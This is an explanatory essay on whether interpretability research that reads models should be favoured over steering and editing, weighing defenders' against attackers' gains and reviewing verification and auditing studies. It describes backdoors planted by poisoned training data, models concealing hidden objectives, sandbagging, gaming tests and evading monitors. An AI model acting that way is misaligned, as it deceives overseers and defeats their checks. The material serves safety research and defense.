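# Prioritizing interpretability research by how much it helps defenders

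## What do interpretability tools do, and who are the attackers and defenders?

Interpretability research studies what happens inside an AI model between its input and its output. Some of its tools inspect a model without changing it, while others alter the model's internals to change its behavior. Both kinds can make AI systems safer, and both can help people who mean harm, though perhaps not to the same degree. Researchers and funders who care about safety therefore face the question of whether to favor work that helps defenders more than it helps attackers, and whether that would mean favoring tools that read a model over tools that change it. The answers depend on how the tools work and on who the attackers and defenders are.

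### Inside a model

A language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude is a long calculation on lists of numbers. Training sets the model's weights, usually billions of numbers, which then stay the same from one user to the next. When someone types a sentence, the software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer uses its weights to compute an update, which it adds to the token's list. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, written h below. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes h at any layer as the starting list plus all the updates added so far.

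Suppose a researcher wants to know how a model represents something harmless, such as whether a text is formal or casual. A single entry in the list is usually a poor guide, because one entry often responds to several unrelated things. The standard explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that models represent far more concepts than their lists have entries, so concepts have to share entries. Researchers therefore look for a direction. The list h can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. If activations from casual sentences cluster in one region and activations from formal sentences in another, an arrow from the formal cluster to the casual one is a direction for tone, and a new sentence's position along the arrow indicates how casual it is. A feature is a structure of this sort, most often a direction, that corresponds to some concept. Barez and colleagues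 treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation; for some concepts, a curved surface fits better than a straight line.

To find the tone direction this way, somebody first has to think of tone and collect examples of it. A sparse autoencoder does without the list of concepts. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on, and rewrites each activation as a weighted sum of them:

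h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Training penalizes the network for inaccurate reconstruction and for using many directions at once, so for any token almost all the z's are zero. Many of the resulting features match something a person can name. People or other models name the features afterwards by looking at the texts on which each is most active, but a plausible name does not prove that the model uses the feature.

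In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) used this method to look for casual tone in Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, with published dictionaries of 131,072 features. They gathered English, Hebrew and Russian sentences in which the same word is sometimes literal and sometimes slang, as when "fire" means a burning building or a good movie. For each feature, they measured how much more often it was active on the slang uses than on the literal ones, and they kept the top 100 in each language. At layer 20, ten features were in the top 100 for all three languages. When they shuffled the slang and literal labels 10,000 times, the overlap averaged less than one feature and never exceeded seven, so the original overlap is unlikely to be due to chance. But no single feature was enough to detect slang. One of the most precise was right 97% of the time when active, but was active on only 24%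 of the slang tokens.

### Reading and changing

The simplest tool for reading a model is the linear probe. A researcher takes activations from some casual sentences and some formal ones and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. The classifier learns one number for each entry of the activation. Together these numbers form a vector w, and the probe's score for a new sentence is

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ

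The probe multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score means casual. Most probes also add a constant b and convert the total into a probability. The probe in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) has this form, but it measures grammaticality instead of tone and takes h at a sentence's last token. Another way to get w, which needs no training, is to subtract the average formal activation from the average casual one.

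Probes take almost no extra compute to run, because the model has already computed h. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, called them "really boring" in an interview with 80,000 Hours, but said he had become a convert because they work. A good score shows that information about tone is present at that layer. It doesn't show whether the model uses that information, or whether the probe has picked up something that merely correlates with casual tone, such as short sentences. How well a probe works also depends on the layer. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (2025), probes separated people's own writing from machine text in a neutral style more cleanly at later layers than at earlier ones.

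Steering uses a direction to change what a model writes. While the model is writing, a program adds a multiple of the tone direction to the activations at a chosen layer, and the later layers work from the altered activations. The weights don't change, so the effect ends when the program stops adding the direction. Kialy and colleagues averaged the directions of their ten shared features and added the result at layer 20. A language model then scored the output for formality from 0 to 1 in six languages that hadn't been used to find the features, including Japanese and Amharic. The average score fell from 0.55 at the strongest push toward formal text to 0.25 at the strongest push toward casual text. The language model's scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters in the four languages where the researchers checked. Beyond a certain steering strength, the text itself began to break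 down.

Model editing means finding the weights that contribute most to a particular fact or habit and changing only those. No extra program has to run afterwards, and every copy of the edited model includes the change. Most editing research concerns facts, such as replacing one that is out of date, but editing could in principle change a habit such as tone.

Interpretability tools include read-side methods, which inspect a model's internals without changing what it does, and write-side methods, mainly steering and editing, which alter the internals to change its behavior. Probes are read-side methods, as are three more ambitious ones. Verification tries to establish that a stated property holds for a model over a stated range of inputs. Anomaly detection flags inputs on which the model's internal processing looks unlike its processing on trusted inputs. Enumerative auditing lists a model's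 features or mechanisms as completely as possible and checks the list for dangerous ones.

Researchers draw similar distinctions. In the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) used the phrase "reading, probing, and control" to describe work that studies directions and larger patterns. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, list monitoring a model for dangerous cognition and modifying its mechanisms as separate goals. Geiger (2024), in *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, prefers a three-way split into predicting, controlling and understanding models. This is a little harder to fit into two categories, because understanding could help with either prediction or control.

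Several common methods are hard to classify because they alter the model's internals, but only during an experiment and in order to learn about the model. In ablation, a researcher switches a component off, for example by replacing its output with zeros or with its average value, to see what goes wrong. If the model can no longer write casually, the component mattered for tone. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. For example, a researcher takes h from a casual sentence, inserts it while the model processes a formal one, and checks whether the output turns casual. Amnesic probing removes from h only the part that lies along the probe's direction, leaving h − (w·h / w·w)w, and measures what the model can no longer do. It seems reasonable to classify these methods by purpose and call them reading when they end in a finding. However, anyone who learns which component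 to switch off in an experiment also knows which one to switch off permanently.

Researchers also cannot drop these interventions, because Barez and colleagues include them in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, the branch that seeks the causes of a model's behavior. By their criteria, a probe alone does not qualify.

A probe's direction, w, can also serve as a steering vector. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested directions in both roles on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For deception and for awareness that the stakes are high, trained classifiers gave better detectors, while differences of averages gave better steering vectors. The reverse was true for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). A direction that is good for one job is therefore often a useful start for the other, but not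 always the best choice.

### Who can open the model

All of these methods need white-box access, meaning access to a model's weights and activations as well as its outputs. A chatbot user has only black-box access and cannot compute w·h, because h never leaves the company's servers. With a closed model, only the developer, people the developer gives access to, and anyone who steals the weights have white-box access.

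Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a person who runs the model on their own machine can record every activation and change any number. Three researchers at Ariel University needed little more than a downloadable model and dictionaries that other people had trained and posted to run the tone experiment. Similar dictionaries exist for Llama-3.1-8B, and visitors can browse features on a website called Neuronpedia.

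Developers cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and a probe that monitors for dangerous requests protects such a model only if the person running it keeps the probe on. Changes to the weights are harder to remove, but further training can undo some of them. Zou described Cygnet, a model family whose developers altered the models' internal representations to interrupt harmful output. Some Cygnet models were still unbroken after a month of a public contest, but Zou pointed out that the contest was black-box and thought that attackers with white-box access could probably still find ways in, such as fine-tuning.

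### Four adversaries

"Attacker" can mean several different parties, and a method that works well against one of them may do little against another.

The most familiar attacker is a person who wants a model's help with something harmful, such as a weapon or a cyberattack, and tries to get around its refusals. The defender is the company that runs the model. If the model is closed, the company can examine its internals, while the attacker can only send it text. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. If the model is open-weight, both sides have the same access. The developer then has to do most of its defending before release, because afterwards the attacker can run their own copy.

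A developer can also be an adversary in a looser sense, without meaning any harm. For example, safety researchers might publish how a model stores some skill, and a company might use the result to build more powerful models before anyone can make them safe. This is usually called a capability externality, meaning an unintended contribution of safety research to making AI systems more powerful. Some such contributions are intended, since Sharkey and colleagues count improvements to training and inference (running a finished model) among the field's aims. The defenders are the people who need safety work to keep up, including outside researchers, governments and sometimes a safety team in the same company. Access now favors the adversary, because the developer has full access to its own models and can read everything that others publish, while outside researchers often have only open-weight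 models to study. Keeping weights secret doesn't help, because the developer already has them. Defenders can still choose what to work on and what to publish.

An insider attacks a model before the public uses it. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish two things an insider might plant. A basic backdoor makes the model misbehave when a trigger phrase appears. A sophisticated secret loyalty needs no specific trigger and makes the model work toward the attacker's interests across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoned training data as the main method of attack, and cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The defenders are the rest of the company, outside auditors, and customers such as government agencies. The insider may have the same white-box access as the company's own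 auditors and also knows the trigger, while the auditors must search without knowing whether one exists. These auditors can test the model's outputs or examine its weights and activations for signs of tampering, but customers can often only test outputs.

Outsiders with no special access can carry out the same kind of attack. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1 in 2025 by placing text in public code repositories that ended up in the model's training data.

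The remaining adversary is the model itself, if training has given it aims its developers did not intend. Here the developer is the defender and has the advantage in access. It can record all the activations, run the same input many times, and keep its probes secret. In ordinary use, the model cannot inspect or rewrite its own weights, but it may be able to detect some changes to its activations. Barez and colleagues report evidence that models can sometimes identify a concept that researchers have injected into their activations, without being trained to do so. They also warn that once developers deploy or publish a monitoring method, capable models may learn to represent information in forms that resist it, for instance by spreading a computation over many components. A model that works as an agent on its developer's systems may also acquire some of an employee's access. Banerjee and Aarne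 list misaligned AI agents alongside human insiders among those who might tamper with a model.

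## Who proposes favoring defenders, and how would the benefit be measured?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the idea of choosing research by whom it helps "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). He thought that nobody could reliably stop a technology with large commercial potential, because some people would violate a ban and, for the worst technologies, a single violation could be fatal. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so he recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons. He considered a development neutral for security if it helps offense and defense equally, unless a responsible country makes it.

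Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, applied the idea to whole portfolios of technologies. Their example is low-emission energy, which reduces the harm from fossil fuels by replacing them. They suggest advancing defensive, safety and substitute technologies early, and delaying or halting those that increase risk. This works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and change when it arrives, and they find that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), makes the same argument.

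Knowing in advance which technologies will favor defenders is the harder condition to meet. Nielsen (2024) pointed out in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* that well-informed people often disagree about which technologies are defensive. For example, a country may be more willing to strike first if it has a missile shield, even though the shield looks defensive. Bostrom's own list of technologies to promote included surveillance and superintelligence, and Nielsen suspects that few people today would include superintelligence. Nielsen finds it easier to classify technologies that already exist, such as flame-retardant building materials. By that reasoning, a probe that researchers can test today is easier to judge than verification of a large model, which is still mostly a goal.

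### Hobbhahn's argument

The safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn applied this thinking to interpretability in a 2022 post, *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*. He took much of it from conversations with biosecurity researchers and from podcasts, including an interview with Kevin Esvelt and Jonas Sandbrink.

Hobbhahn's example of bad defensive research is gain-of-function work, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous in order to prepare for it. They certainly end up with a dangerous virus, but they may not get a vaccine. Even if they do, somebody could modify the virus to escape the vaccine, or the virus could spread faster than the vaccine. A broad-spectrum vaccine protects against a whole family of viruses, and scientists can make it without finding or building a deadly virus. Better ventilation and stockpiles of protective equipment are also unlikely to help anyone spread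 a disease.

Hobbhahn argues that much of interpretability favors defenders, by which he means that it improves alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) more than it improves capabilities. The attacker in his argument is therefore mainly the developer who uses safety research to build more powerful models. Some of his six reasons look quite different when the attacker is a person misusing a model, an insider or the model itself.

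One reason is that defenders can use a finding sooner than developers can. If a tool showed that a model was dangerous, people could act immediately, for example by turning the model off, while a developer would still have to turn the insight into a better model. Developers can still benefit later, even from research on how to read a model. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, reported that Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a model that continue a pattern by finding where it occurred before, was a core motivation for two papers on improving capabilities. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, add efficiency gains inspired by the logit lens, a technique that reads a model's intermediate layers as if they were its final prediction. The argument from speed is weaker still for open-weight models,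 because a direction in the model's activations that detects a behavior can often steer it too, which leaves an attacker little further work.

Two more reasons are that interpretability requires neither new capabilities nor deployment. Researchers can study small networks, monitor a model during training, or run only part of it. These advantages matter most against insiders and the model itself, because a company can look for a backdoor or an unintended aim before anyone uses the model. They matter less against people who misuse a hosted chatbot, since those attacks come after release. Hobbhahn also concedes that highly capable models might hide information from the tools. To test a detector, researchers sometimes have to build a model with a known flaw, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team recommends where appropriate. This is a little like gain-of-function research, although a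 small model with a planted backdoor is much less dangerous than a virus.

Interpretability is also fairly general. Researchers first applied the idea of circuits, groups of components that together carry out a task, to image models and then to language models. But generality helps attackers as well as defenders. An attacker's steering vector could work in new languages, as the tone vector of Kialy and colleagues did. A broad-spectrum vaccine is a good investment because it is both general and of little use to attackers. Hobbhahn's point about generality supports only the first part of that comparison.

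Hobbhahn himself is doubtful about preparation and rapid deployment. Nobody can interpret a network before it exists, so defenders can prepare little in advance. He hopes that automated tools could eventually detect dangerous circuits as they form during training. Anthropic's interpretability team is now working toward something similar. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) lists catching misaligned behavior as it happens, in training and in deployment, among the present needs. Fast monitoring would help against a misaligned model and against misuse of hosted models, but not against misuse of downloaded ones.

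The remaining reason, necessity, seems to be the best of the six. Hobbhahn thinks that alignment will probably need a detailed understanding of models, while developers can improve capabilities by trying things and keeping what works. Attackers can also do without interpretability, since jailbreaks need only text and backdoors need only poisoned training data. Auditors searching for an unknown trigger and developers who suspect that a model is hiding its aims have fewer alternatives. Defenders need a model's internals less for ordinary misuse, because they can also check its inputs and outputs. Even if the field as a whole is necessary, that is little help in choosing which project to fund next.

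One commenter accepted the argument from necessity but doubted that the other five would hold for the tools available when AI reaches human level. The commenter worried that a misaligned model trained on the internet would already know how published tools work and what researchers expected to see, and might use that knowledge to manipulate the results. Another reader observed that Hobbhahn and the critic had different threats in mind, so neither was answering the other's argument.

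Hobbhahn thinks defenders have a clearer advantage from general interpretability methods than from understanding one specific phenomenon very well, which might give them almost none. He worries most about cases where researchers understand a system well enough to improve it but not why it improved. He compares these cases to scaling laws, which predict how performance grows with model size, data and computing power. He gives Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a small network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule, as an example of a possible risk. Other people might use the insight to make models learn faster, though Hobbhahn still thought it right to publish. Nanda replied that this kind of interpretability work worried him least, because it concerned toy models far from the state of the art. Neither of them distinguished between reading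 a model and changing it.

### Does anyone put reading first?

Hobbhahn and Chan came closest to proposing this in 2023, when they advised researchers on how widely to share their results. They thought that probes and other tools for detecting something in a model were less dangerous to share, because such work rarely has far-reaching consequences. Foundational insights worried them more, since those can lead to big changes in how developers design and train models. They offered this as an intuition, without data.

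The same post includes opinions from other researchers. Stephen Casper noted that many methods for making networks more interpretable also make them perform worse. He named model editing as an exception, which could be a reason to be more careful with it. But Nanda wanted the field to value the steerability of models as well as scientific understanding, and was particularly interested in using interpretability to improve training from human feedback. He expected such work to boost both capabilities and alignment, but still thought it important to practice. He also cared more about which research people do than about what they publish. He thought that if a project would be harmful to publish, its researchers should probably have worked on something else.

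In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Shovelain and McKernon (2023) advise researchers to consider safer subtopics. They consider it much safer to work out an AI's values than its plans, because knowledge of its plans could help improve its planning. They also prefer explanations for humans to explanations for AI systems, which might use them for self-improvement. All of these are forms of reading a model, so their advice separates safer from riskier kinds of reading but leaves open whether steering is worse.

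Reviews of the field warn about write-side methods. Bereska and Gavves note that editing could remove dangerous knowledge from a model but could also serve censorship. Barez and colleagues write that editing can insert misinformation as easily as it can correct errors, and that steering can induce harmful behavior as easily as suppress it. The reviews also warn about read-side methods, because attackers who learn which features a monitor watches may be able to write inputs that don't activate those features. Barez and colleagues recommend spreading investment across interpretability, behavioral tests, monitoring, governance and other safety work, and estimating the marginal safety gain before any large investment in interpretability. They don't think the risk of misuse justifies restricting interpretability research.

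Two leading labs have moved toward reading for other reasons. Lindsey says that Anthropic's team now focuses on monitoring and on finding the causes of unwanted behavior, partly because newer models do more reasoning that doesn't appear in their output, and partly because recent incidents needed investigating. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team was turning to immediately useful work. The team's priorities include probes that take little compute, but also steering vectors that make a model less aware that it is being tested, and changes to a model's internals during training. The team chose these projects for their usefulness to safety and did not favor reading over writing.

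None of these sources recommends funding research on reading models ahead of research on steering and editing them in order to favor defenders. Anyone defending that proposal has to assemble the case from scattered remarks, mainly Hobbhahn's general argument, the comment about probing, and the warnings about editing. The proposal is still worth evaluating, but no expert consensus supports it.

### A measure of differential benefit

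To compare projects, a funder needs a way to weigh defenders' gains against attackers'. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, list six factors that affect this balance: raw capability, who has access, how easily people can adapt the system, how it spreads, what safeguards exist, and the social context. They don't combine the factors into a number. They argue that attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. They also note that the same AI system can favor offense in one domain and defense in another, which suggests doing a separate calculation for each adversary.

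A simple measure of differential benefit, D, is

D = (S_d × U_d × A_d) − (S_a × U_a × A_a)

where d stands for defenders and a for attackers. U is counterfactual uplift, meaning what the method adds beyond what its user could already do by other means. A probe that catches only the requests that an existing text filter already catches has a U_d of zero. Likewise, a steering method gives attackers little if they could remove a model's refusals just as cheaply by fine-tuning it. A is adoption, the share of each group that would actually use the method. S is what is at stake, measured as the harm that the method would prevent or cause if both U and A were 1. Both sides have to use the same unit of harm.

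Suppose a funder is comparing a verification tool for small models, a probe that detects requests for help with weapons, and a general steering method. These projects and the numbers below are invented. The steering method has higher stakes because it applies to more kinds of behavior.

| Imaginary project | Defenders' gain (S × U × A) | Attackers' gain (S × U × A) | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
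| Verification tool | 100 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 1 | 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Probe | 100 × 0.10 × 0.60 = 6 | 100 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.6 | 5.4 | 10 |
| Steering method | 200 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 20 | 200 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 8 | 12 | 2.5 |

Ranking the projects by ratio puts verification first and steering last, while ranking them by difference reverses the order. Both measures always give the same answer on whether a project does more good than harm, because the ratio is above 1 whenever the difference is above zero. The rankings differ because the ratio doesn't reflect the size of the benefit. A project that gave attackers nothing would have an infinite ratio, even if it barely helped defenders.

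If the projects cost the same and the funder can afford only one, the difference is the better measure. If costs differ, the funder should divide the difference by cost. A steering project that needed three times as many researchers as the probe would then score 4, below the probe's 5.4. The ratio becomes useful when the funder limits how much the work may help attackers. With a limit of 0.6, the funder could support one probe project, worth 6 to defenders, or twelve equally good verification projects, worth 12 in total, if that many exist.

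Hobbhahn and Chan think it likely that an interpretability method's potential to increase capabilities is proportional to its usefulness for alignment, which would count against prioritizing read-side methods. Suppose attackers gain a fixed fraction k of what defenders gain. The ratio of defenders' gain to attackers' gain is then 1/k for every project, so it can't be used to rank them. The difference between the two gains is (1 − k) times the defenders' gain, so as long as k is below 1, the best project is the one that helps defenders most. The case for favoring read-side methods therefore depends on k being lower for reading than for steering and editing, or on reading being more useful to defenders.

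### The inputs that nobody can estimate yet

Some of the inputs can be estimated. To measure how much a probe helps defenders, a company can run it alongside its existing filters and count the additional harmful requests it catches at the same rate of false alarms. Funders can ask companies whether they would adopt the probe. If the adversary is a developer racing ahead, researchers can test a model's general abilities with and without the method. This test would reveal only direct improvements, so it would have missed the influence of the discovery of induction heads, which gave other people ideas for new designs.

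The attackers' side is harder to estimate. Researchers can measure how much faster a new method removes refusals than fine-tuning does, which gives a rough idea of U_a for one task. But nobody knows how many malicious people would use the method, and that number could jump if one skilled person packaged it for others. The ranking can depend on such guesses. If the steering method's uplift for attackers were 0.20 instead of 0.10, its difference would fall from 12 to 4, below the probe's, and above 0.25 the project would do net harm.

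The stakes are probably the least certain input. Fraud can be counted from records, but no comparable records exist for a catastrophe caused by a misaligned model, so S has to come from forecasts. Averages can also mislead if, as Hobbhahn and Chan expect, a few findings have most of the impact, good or bad. They warn that a researcher can infer little from five harmless publications about whether a major one will be harmless too.

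The inputs can also affect one another. If many companies adopt the same published probe, attackers have more reason to learn how to evade it, and U_d falls as A_d rises. Nielsen recommends regular re-evaluation by independent evaluators, which would catch changes like this but may not help much with a new idea. In a comment on Hobbhahn and Chan's post, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq doubted that anyone could tell in advance which insights would help alignment more than capabilities, and expected the answer to become clear only years after publication.

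## What can verification and auditing establish about a model?

Verification is meant to prove claims about a model, and enumerative auditing is meant to produce a complete list of its features. Other audits are less ambitious. In these, people or AI agents search a model for a hidden problem and report whether they found one. So far, proofs exist only for very small models or small pieces of larger ones. Nobody has a complete list of features for a large language model, and auditors of large models find some planted problems and miss others.

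### Proving that a property holds

Suppose a network for reading handwritten digits correctly labels a picture as a 7. A common task in formal verification is to prove that the label stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount ε. There are far too many possible pictures to test one at a time. Instead, a program called a verifier takes the whole range of pictures at once and calculates, layer by layer, a lower and an upper limit for each value the network computes. If the score for 7 must lie between 4 and 9, and every other digit's score must lie between −3 and 2, then 7 always gets the highest score and the proof is complete. If the limits overlap, the verifier can divide the range of pictures into smaller pieces and try each one. It either finds a proof, finds a counterexample (a picture in the range that gets a different label), or runs out of time without an answer.

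Researchers compare neural network verifiers in a yearly competition. In 2025, a verifier earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for an incorrect one. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the organizers, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), still call neural network verification an open problem.

A proof like this covers only the neighborhood of one input, so a very different picture could still fool the network. Somebody also has to write the property as a formula. That is easy for "the label stays 7", but nobody knows how to do it for "the model doesn't deceive its users".

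### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove something about all of a model's inputs by first working out how the model does its job. They trained 151 copies of a tiny one-layer transformer to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so a computer can check them all, but this quickly becomes impossible for longer inputs. Gross and colleagues wanted a much shorter proof of a claim of the form

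average accuracy over all inputs ≥ b

with b as high as possible.

They found from the weights that the model attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. They used the model's structure to prove that if the model is right on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on related, more complicated inputs. Shorter proofs used more of the explanation to group inputs and simplify parts of the calculation.

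| What the proof checks | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Only the simple inputs | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Groups of simple inputs, using the worst case in each | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same groups, without one algebraic refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

Checking only the simple inputs takes about four million times less arithmetic than checking everything, and it lowers the proved accuracy by less than five points. The shorter proofs lower it much more, because researchers have to assume that any part of the model they leave out takes whatever value would hurt accuracy most. In practice the leftover errors do little damage, but researchers can't use that fact in a proof unless they know why it is true. When Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices separately, the worst-case error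 was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better tools for finding proofs would not be enough to make this approach work on large models.

Compact proofs can also test how good an explanation is, because among proofs of the same length, more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs mainly as such a test, and cites follow-up work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

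Other recent work proves different kinds of claims, still on small models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check whether a short symbolic description exactly matches a circuit on a declared set of inputs. If it doesn't, the solver can return a counterexample. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that a mechanism found on one input persists on nearby inputs. Its certificates reach through four layers of a synthetic transformer, and it demonstrates their use for pruning (removing unneeded parts) on a model with 1,218 parameters. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) attributes the small scale of both proofs and verified circuits to the difficulty of scaling the techniques to modern transformers.

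### Listing every feature

Testing a model's outputs can't show that it will never deliberately deceive anyone, because there are always more inputs to try. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) hoped researchers could get around this by listing all of a model's features. That would let them make statements about every feature, and perhaps show that certain kinds of circuits don't exist. This approach is called enumerative safety.

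An enumerative audit would follow the three steps that Sharkey and colleagues describe for reverse engineering: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the descriptions. The auditors would then look for dangerous parts and, if they found none, conclude that the model was safe. Each stage has problems.

A sparse autoencoder only approximates an activation. The model's later layers use the whole activation, but an auditor who reads only the features misses the remainder. Training keeps this remainder small on ordinary text, but it may be larger on unusual text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used verifiers to prove an upper bound on every entry of the remainder, one layer at a time, when synonyms replace words in a sentence. For an early layer of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the bound was below 1, about as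 much as the activations themselves moved under the same changes. The errors grew in later layers, arguably too much for the features to support a meaningful interpretation. Retraining an autoencoder with verification in mind cut the bound by about 90%. Even then, they could guarantee a place in the top 20 for only two or three of the 20 most active features. They attribute this partly to GPT-2 itself, because replacing a single word changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

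The features are also less stable than a list suggests. Barez and colleagues describe autoencoders that learn duplicate features, and others that learn different features when trained from a different random seed. Features can also split in larger dictionaries, where a single feature for lying might become separate features for bluffing at cards, lying about one's age and telling white lies. In a related problem called absorption, the general lying feature might stay inactive during a bluff at cards because the bluffing feature covers those cases. An auditor who watched only the general feature would miss them. Since the list depends on the dictionary's size and on chance, it is unclear what a complete one would be.

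Feature labels can also cause errors. A feature labeled "weapons" might have no influence on what the model writes, and checking this by ablation takes a lot of work when a dictionary has 100,000 features. Even an accurate label may not show whether a feature is dangerous. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) gives the example of a feature that responds to guns, which could mean that the model is dangerous or that it can recognize a dangerous gun. Segerie adds that dangerous properties, such as the ability to hack, are combinations of many parts that might each look harmless.

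Finally, a model can contain a feature that is missing from the list. An autoencoder learns from a sample of text, and if a backdoor's trigger never appears in that sample, the autoencoder has no example of the backdoor at work. A model could also be willing to deceive people before it has formed any plan to. Segerie quotes the safety researcher Evan Hubinger's analogy of a factory-cleaning robot, which need not have any plan for what it would do in a jungle. The features an autoencoder misses are probably rare ones, and an attacker who plants a backdoor wants it to be rare. Checking 95% of features therefore probably gives a weaker guarantee than the roughly 95% that one commenter on Segerie's post suggested might come from checking a random 95%.

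### Searching for a hidden objective

Auditors can use an incomplete list, because they only need a clue. To measure how well auditors do, researchers run games in which they plant a problem in a model and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how training scored its answers, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective, according to a summary in *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests. These games need skilled people, who can't play the same game again once they know the answer.

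Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They gave each version of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or quietly favoring Russia's interests. Some versions learned the behavior from sample conversations and others from invented documents that described it. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker method or a stronger one that also penalized confessions. The 14 behaviors and four kinds of training produced 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about its hidden behavior. An audit succeeded if any guess was right, and the agent audited each combination of model and tool 16 times.

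With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tools were black-box ones. Letting the agent make the target model continue plain text, outside the usual chat format, did not help by itself, because the agent often failed to use the tool. When a second AI model wrote many varied texts for the target model to continue, success rose to 58.0%. With the same kind of help, success rose to 53.2% for a tool that makes the target model write the user's side of a conversation, and to 51.6% for one that forces its answer to begin with chosen words.

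White-box tools did worse, and their value depended on how the researchers had trained the models. On the easiest models to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, compared with 86.6% for the best black-box tool. On models with the stronger training, the agent scored three to four points lower with white-box tools than with chat alone. These averages include two forms of steering, one of which was harmful overall, so they don't isolate the effect of tools that only read activations. Of those tools, sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any type of model, and the best was the activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, the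 average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points.

Some individual cases look better for white-box tools. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features about AI governance, asked about policy, and succeeded in 8. It succeeded in 14 with an activation oracle and in 15 with two black-box tools. Another model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the known tests. The autoencoder showed features about the format of programming competitions, but the agent didn't follow up on them and kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues think that more capable agents may make better use of their tools. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025, so their results may underestimate what white-box auditing can do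 now.

Test models can also mislead, because a tool's score partly reflects how researchers built them. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted medical biases in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, such as recommending lower doses when the patient is Asian, and had an AI agent audit 163 of them. Three white-box tools, again including steering, all helped the agent find the racial bias, but steering made it worse at finding a bias about age. For a set of 80 models that other researchers had released, Wang and colleagues installed the same hidden rules again with a training method that did less damage to general abilities. The models that regained the most ability also tended to become easier to read with the logit lens. But better-preserved abilities did not always make a bias easier to detect. A white-box tool recovered more about the racial bias from models that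 had kept more medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias from models that had kept more of their chat quality.

Planted behaviors may also be easier to find than ones that arise on their own. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model, while a problem that emerges during ordinary training might be more spread out.

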